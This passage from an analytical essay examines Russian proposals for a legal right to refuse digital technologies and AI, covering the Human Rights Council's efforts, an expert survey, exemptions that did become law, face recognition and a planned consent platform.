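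Naumov wants a non-digital alternative only in areas listed in federal law. Experts from several disciplines would first identify the areas where technology might endanger people's interests. He would start with education, to protect children. In the listed areas, silence would count as refusal. Consent would have to be explicit, informed and voluntary, and a person could withdraw it at any time.

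Ashmanov's example of the wrong default is the Unified Biometric System. Organisations transferred people's data to it without asking for their consent, and under the 2022 law anyone who objected had to go to a public service centre and refuse in writing.

The rules on debt collection give him a better model. Russian law allows a robot to telephone a debtor, but the debtor must be told that the caller is a robot and be able to continue the conversation with a person. Naumov calls the rule progressive, though he thinks violations remain widespread and wants tougher penalties. The rule covers only the conversation, so the debtor still owes the money, and the person may only be reading out what the system shows.

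Naumov and Ashmanov agree on the central point that a person who refuses should keep his rights. Naumov is more cautious about scope, since the passage in the 2021 report covers all electronic dealings with the state and society. But he goes further on the means, proposing refusal as the default, duties on businesses as well as the state, compulsory labelling of anything involving AI, and perhaps "zones" free of AI. In protected areas he would also ban giving digital services advantages over traditional ones. If the list of protected areas had included public services, this ban would have ruled out the old Gosuslugi discount on state fees.

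In an expert survey that Naumov helped to run, published in 2024, 54% said that the law should contain a right to refuse digital technologies. His version of this right still leaves a gap when software sorts applications without the applicant's knowledge. She can refuse a chatbot because she deals with it directly, but she would have to be told that a scoring program exists before she could refuse it.

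### A fine for a shadow

In 2016 a Moscow driver received a fine because a traffic camera recorded his car's shadow crossing a solid line. The car itself had stayed in its lane. The traffic police cancelled the fine after the press reported the case.

He had notice that a machine was involved, because a camera fine identifies the device that recorded the offence. The photograph partly explained the decision, since it showed that the system had taken a shadow for a car, though not why. Formally, a human also made the decision, because under Russia's Code of Administrative Offences an official signs each of these fines electronically. That signature also makes it hard to argue that the decision was "solely" automated under Article 16. But it did nothing to protect him, since anyone who looked carefully at the photograph would have seen the mistake.

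Human reviewers were able to correct the mistake because the driver had the photograph. Without it, he would have had to disprove the camera's record by showing where his car had been on an ordinary day. Publicity may also have helped, but most drivers cannot count on that. Many will pay the fine, especially since the state offers a discount for paying promptly.

A right to refuse AI would not have helped him. A traffic camera, like the school cameras in Perm, films everyone who passes, and a driver who could opt out would also be free to speed.

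## What has been proposed and how others have responded

Ashmanov first tried to write a right to refuse digital technologies into Russian law in early 2020, when he backed a proposed constitutional chapter. The chapter was not among the amendments Russia adopted that July. Those amendments did make the federal authorities responsible for people's security in the use of information technology and digital data. This allows parliament to legislate, but it gives individuals no right to cite when they want to refuse a digital service.

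By October he was asking for ordinary legislation. At a Council conference on human rights during the Covid-19 pandemic, he called for a "digital code", according to the BEARR Trust's *Russia: HRC warns of risk of digital discrimination* (2020). The code would protect privacy, online identity and the right to refuse to enter the digital sphere. He said government bodies were "enthusiastically digitalising everything and everyone", and feared that tracking people would lead to "social ratings".

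Moscow, for example, had recently made Covid patients install an app called Social Monitoring, which tracked their location and required selfies to prove they were at home. Many people complained about unreasonable fines. Fadeyev admitted to the conference that there had been many mistakes, but thought the authorities had dealt with the complaints efficiently.

He was more troubled by remote schooling. More than three million children lived in low-income families that could not afford a computer for each child, and the Council had asked the Duma to find a way to provide them. The right Ashmanov proposes would instead oblige schools to teach these children without computers. Most of the families would probably have preferred the computers, so people who want to be online but cannot afford it would still need help even if they had a right to refuse.

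### The instruction of 2020 and what became of it

The Council raised the subject with Putin at a meeting on 10 December 2020. *The Right to Refuse from Digital Technologies* (Fedotov, Naumov, Deyneko and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what followed. Mikhail Fedotov, a lawyer, chaired the Council before Fadeyev.

Participants warned Putin that the rapid digitalisation of state planning and administration threatened citizens' rights. He told the government to work with the Council on a concept, or policy document, for protecting rights in the digital space, and on a plan for carrying it out that would include lessons in digital literacy and "digital hygiene". Fedotov and colleagues do not say who raised the matter, so their account does not show that Ashmanov prompted the instruction. In their summary, the instruction does not include a right to refuse, and digital literacy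 lessons prepare people to use the systems that Ashmanov wants them to be able to refuse.

In late 2021, the Council report that Ashmanov co-wrote returned to the idea of refusal. It called not using digital technology a natural right and found that this right was frequently violated. In 2022, a working group from several government departments drafted the concept Putin had asked for, and the draft agreed with much of Ashmanov's position. It called for people to enjoy their rights equally whether or not they use information technology, whatever their reasons.

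The government had still not approved the draft when Fedotov and colleagues published their article in 2024. They report that technology businesses and some officials often criticise such provisions. The critics argue that the restrictions would slow Russia's digital economy and make its companies less competitive, and that most citizens willingly give up some rights for convenience. The growth argument is somewhat persuasive against limits on collecting data, which many products depend on, but much less so against keeping a paper form, since that costs the agency money without stopping anyone from building software.

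If the concept had been approved, it would only have guided the officials who draft laws. A pensioner whom a clerk turned away and told to use the portal could not have won a case with it. Parliament would still have had to turn the line about equal rights into a statute.

Later meetings with Putin have produced even fewer visible results. On 9 December 2025 the Council discussed the safety of Russians in the digital environment, alongside compatriots abroad, soldiers' families and pardons for some non-violent offenders, according to *俄总统人权理事会主席：普京计划12月会见人权理事会成员* (2026), a report from the Chinese service of the news agency Sputnik. "Safety" could cover data leaks, but it could equally mean telephone fraud, which the government was already fighting. Two months earlier Putin had assured a conference of ombudsmen that Russia was consistently taking measures to protect citizens' digital rights,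 according to Interfax's *AI development unlocks new opportunities for economic growth, while bearing serious risks* (2025). That assurance does not rule out closing every in-person service counter.

The Council is also in a weak position to press Putin. The day before the 2025 meeting, he added more supporters of the war in Ukraine to the Council, and The Moscow Times' *Putin Adds War Supporters to Russia's Human Rights Council* (2025) notes that critics fault it for failing to challenge him. Ashmanov kept his seat in the November 2026 reshuffle. As of 6 December, the next meeting had not yet taken place, according to Ведомости.

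### Small exemptions that did become law

While the proposal for a general right stalled, Russia granted some narrow rights to refuse. Fedotov and colleagues trace the idea of refusal to a movement of Orthodox believers in the early 2000s who objected to the taxpayer number (INN), which some feared was the seal of the Antichrist. In 2006 parliament changed the Tax Code to let people who are not sole traders give their personal details on tax returns instead of the number.

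The article treats this as the first step towards a right to refuse digital technologies. That is a generous reading, because the tax service can still assign a number to a person who never writes it down. But the believers, who got their concession from parliament, did better than the people who later asked the courts to cancel their SNILS numbers.

Education offers a more useful precedent. Under a rule adopted in October 2023 and in force since September 2024, a student can refuse electronic learning in writing, and the school or university must then teach without it. Within education, this is very close to what Ashmanov wants. The right was also fairly cheap to grant, because schools already employ teachers and own classrooms. A bank that has closed its last branch in a town would have to spend far more to honour a similar request.

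By contrast, in December 2023 the health minister announced a compulsory move to electronic medical records during 2024. Around the same time, Moscow's health department issued rules for audio-recording appointments at city clinics. After an outcry, it removed the step identifying the patient and required clinics to store recordings without linking them to a patient or doctor. Fedotov and colleagues mention no option to decline the recording. The changes gave patients who objected more privacy, which many of them wanted, but did not help those who simply did not want a microphone in the room.

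### What the experts wanted

Fedotov and his co-authors, together with Naumov's law firm, ran their survey between September and November 2023 on the website of a UNESCO chair at HSE University. More than 200 people, including lawyers, business people, officials, lecturers and students, answered it while registering for a Moscow conference on media law.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should the law protect a choice about using driverless transport? | Yes 72%; no 22% |
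| What should the law say about software that screens job applicants? | Employers may use it if they tell applicants 37%; ban it in certain fields 23%; ban it entirely 13%; allow only certified systems 11%; allow it without notice 9% |
| Should the law regulate robots that answer the telephone? | Yes, callers must learn whether they are talking to a robot 45%; yes, with detailed rules 42%; no 12% |
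| Should callers be able to reach a human operator? | Always 82%; in cases listed by law 9%; only at state bodies 6%; no 3% |
| Should people be able to deal with public bodies in person? | Always, free of charge 77%; in cases listed by law 16%; no, but teach everyone digital skills 5% |
| Where may a city use automated video monitoring? | Only where there is a real threat 42%; everywhere except private property 37%; everywhere 14%; nowhere 5% |
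| Should the law contain a right to refuse digital technologies? | Yes, now 54%; yes, later 31%; no 12% |

In all, 85% of respondents wanted the law to include the general right now or later, slightly more than wanted a human operator or in-person public services in every case. They agreed less about when to introduce it. At least 23% of respondents must have wanted in-person public services everywhere without wanting the general right introduced now. Some of those who rejected the right entirely commented that nobody can stop digitalisation. This objection is weak because a person who pays in cash does not stop anyone else from paying by phone.

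The sharpest disagreement was about hiring. The survey asked whether applicants should have a separate right to demand that a member of staff consider them instead of software. Respondents could choose among bans, certification, notice and letting employers use such systems freely, and none of the answers the article reports is a plain yes. Fedotov and colleagues interpret the result as showing that 87% would tolerate such systems, but that figure includes the 23% who would ban them in certain fields. The survey is good evidence that these people want a human on the telephone, but it provides little evidence about whether they want a right to a human decision.

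People who worked in business were split between letting employers use the software freely and requiring them to tell applicants first, with slightly more favouring the requirement. Lawyers and students presumably imagined themselves as the applicant.

The authors do not claim that their sample is representative and say openly that they support the right. People who sign up for a conference on media law have probably thought about surveillance more than most. But more than half were young or middle-aged, and the authors expect older Russians to trust technology even less. None of the questions mentioned what the alternatives would cost, an omission that matters most for the 77% who wanted them free of charge. A survey that gave taxpayers a price would be more useful to a minister.

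### Fadeyev turns to the Constitution

РАПСИ reports that in June 2026 Fadeyev named four articles of the Russian constitution that he thought digitalisation was eroding. Article 19 guarantees equal rights regardless of circumstances, but he said tens of millions of Russians are not online, and that during the pandemic some schoolchildren climbed trees with aerials to get a signal for their lessons. Articles 23 and 24 protect private life, but he argued that anybody can now compile a fuller file on a person than the KGB once could. Article 34 forbids monopolies, and he described Moscow's taxi market as an absolute monopoly.

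Ashmanov's figure of "tens of millions" is probably too high if it counts only people with no internet at all, since about nine in ten Russians use it. It is more plausible if he also counted people who go online but cannot manage official websites.

His equality argument is the most promising legal basis for a non-digital alternative that any Russian official has offered, because it starts from an existing right. It works well for a widow in a village with no signal, but poorly for a programmer in Moscow who would rather not have a Gosuslugi account, because a court could find that nobody has excluded him. The 2021 report and the draft concept would protect both of them, because neither requires people to give a reason for refusing.

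Fadeyev was also sceptical about consent. On 2 July he told a commission of the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, that people had agreed to give up their data only because they would otherwise be removed from digital life, according to Новоселова (2026), *Главная угроза эпохи - расчеловечивание*. Ashmanov's complaint about the smartphone is similar. Alexei Pushkov, who chaired the session, spoke of dependence on digital services and of algorithms gently squeezing people out, according to Совет Федерации's *Сенаторы и эксперты обсудили перспективы дегуманизации в эпоху искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

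Both men were discussing a report on AI and human nature called *The Spirit of Victory and the World Humanitarian Agenda*. Fadeyev presented it but called it the work of colleagues, so its proposals are not the Council's. The report sets five "red lines". Two of them are that digital systems should not make fundamental decisions about human life and the body, and that sentences, justice and laws must have human authors. The others concern culture, the upbringing of children and nuclear weapons. The line on justice amounts to a right to a human decision, but only in the courts and lawmaking, so it would not cover a decision to refuse someone a benefit.

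Fadeyev used the phrase "digital totalitarianism" in June, over three months before Putin did at Valdai. He applied it to the ideas of Alex Karp and Peter Thiel, the American founders of the data-analysis company Palantir. Like Putin, he saw the danger abroad, although his own examples were the Moscow taxi market and Russian schools.

Ashmanov asked only for a serious discussion and said there was no need to rush to change the Constitution. That is reasonable, since Article 19 already covers what he needs. But he did not propose an ordinary law on paper applications, which would not require a constitutional amendment.

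### "It is voluntary"

In response to demands for a right to refuse, the Bank of Russia has said that citizens can choose whether to use the digital rouble and that it will circulate alongside cash, and the digital ministry has said that giving biometrics is also voluntary.

These assurances are worth having, but they don't guarantee that the alternative will remain available. A central bank can keep printing banknotes while commercial banks close the branches and cash machines where people get them. Fedotov and colleagues call it ethically unacceptable for banks to stop handling a matter in person and move it entirely online. The state can promise not to force people onto the new system at almost no cost, but it needs a budget to keep the old one running.

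The digital ministry's planned consent platform would go further by giving Russians a list of the consents they have given to banks, clinics, shops and others, which they now lack. All 2.6 million organisations that handle personal data would have to report the consents they hold to a single system, according to CNews. Citizens would see on Gosuslugi who was processing their data, how and why. They could also withdraw consents there, including those given offline, and report possible violations, according to Самусенко (2026), *На "Госуслугах" можно будет отзывать согласия на обработку персональных данных*. The ministry published the draft at the end of September 2026 as part of a package against online fraud.

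Companies object to the cost of sending billions of records to the platform, and they warn that small businesses may not be able to afford it. Although the platform is meant to protect personal data, it would also give the state another valuable database that could leak. A full list of someone's consents would show where he banks and which clinic he attends.

Under the existing personal data law, a person without a Gosuslugi account can withdraw consent by writing to the organisation, which must normally stop processing and destroy the data within 30 days unless it has another legal ground to keep them. The ministry's announcement of the platform does not mention a paper option. If the platform is only online, he will not know whom to write to. An easy remedy would be for a clerk at a My Documents centre to print the list and enter the withdrawals for him.

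The platform would not help much against the state itself. Agencies often process data because a law requires it, and in those cases there is no consent to withdraw.

### The people who watch the cameras

Russian digital-rights groups have worked on face recognition, a problem that consent does little to solve. OVD-Info, which tracks political arrests, has documented how police use the technology in the Moscow metro to detain activists, sometimes before a protest has begun. Roskomsvoboda, which campaigns on internet freedom, has called for a moratorium on it. In 2020 one of its volunteers, Anna Kuznetsova, paid a black-market seller about 16,000 roubles for a record of where the city's cameras had filmed her over the previous month. Her purchase supports Ashmanov's point about leaks better than any of his own reported examples.

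In July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Russian police's use of face recognition to trace Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The court found that this use violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and that Russian law set no adequate limits on the technology. Russia had by then stopped carrying out the court's new rulings.

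Fedotov and colleagues found a similar gap in the official documents. The government's plan for "safe city" systems lists face recognition among their functions, but neither that plan nor Moscow's own strategy nor the preliminary national standard describes how it should be done. Moscow had more than 225,000 cameras in 2022, and the city credited them with helping to solve over 9,400 crimes that year. That benefit, roughly one solved crime for every 24 cameras, explains why a ban has so little support even among the experts in the survey. Fedotov and colleagues suggest extending the presumption of innocence to give law-abiding people a right not to be identified.

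A right like that would work only as a rule for the police. For example, officers could need a judge's permission to search for a face, and the system could delete everyone else's data after a few days. The activists' demands, which cover the street, therefore complement Ashmanov's proposed right, which covers clinics and shops. Neither group has made a well-known comment on his proposal. The groups and Ashmanov would be unlikely allies anyway, because the state consults him but has labelled both groups "foreign agents".

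### Freedom to refuse, freedom to look

A critic could accuse Ashmanov and Fadeyev of defending people's freedom to refuse digital technologies but not their freedom to choose how to use them. In 2024 Ashmanov reportedly said that AI assistants should give children a single answer, and in 2026 Fadeyev reportedly called the use of VPNs unnatural. The critic could argue that a person competent to refuse Gosuslugi is also competent to decide which websites to read.

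In May 2024 Fadeyev complained that the Russian voice assistants Alisa and Marusya would not answer "Who does Donbas belong to?" or "What happened in Bucha?", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). He had expected propaganda from ChatGPT, but found that it gave one side's opinion and then the other's. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, so most Russians would need a VPN to use it.

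The best reply on their behalf is that the two freedoms protect people from different things. A patient may refuse an operation without gaining a right to any drug he likes. Similarly, the state can owe a pensioner a paper form, because she needs her pension and only the state provides it, without owing anybody access to a particular website. It is also not censorship for a parent to want a chatbot to be careful with a seven-year-old, and every country decides what to put in children's textbooks.

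This reply works for paper forms and cash. A government could block half the internet and still honour a right to pay in cash, and its hypocrisy would not make that right less useful to the people who rely on it. The defence of the single answer is weaker. Adults dispute what happened in Bucha, and giving a child who asks about it only one approved answer hides that dispute from her.

The reply also fails when people don't know there is something to refuse. They can't object to a camera system or a leaky database they haven't heard of, and in December 2021 Russia blocked OVD-Info's website. Muscovites now need one of the tools that Fadeyev dislikes to read the group's findings on face recognition in the metro.

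The right to refuse digital technologies would also do little for people who refuse the messenger MAX. The non-digital alternative is a letter or a visit, but almost all of them want a different messenger. The authorities have restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram since August 2025.
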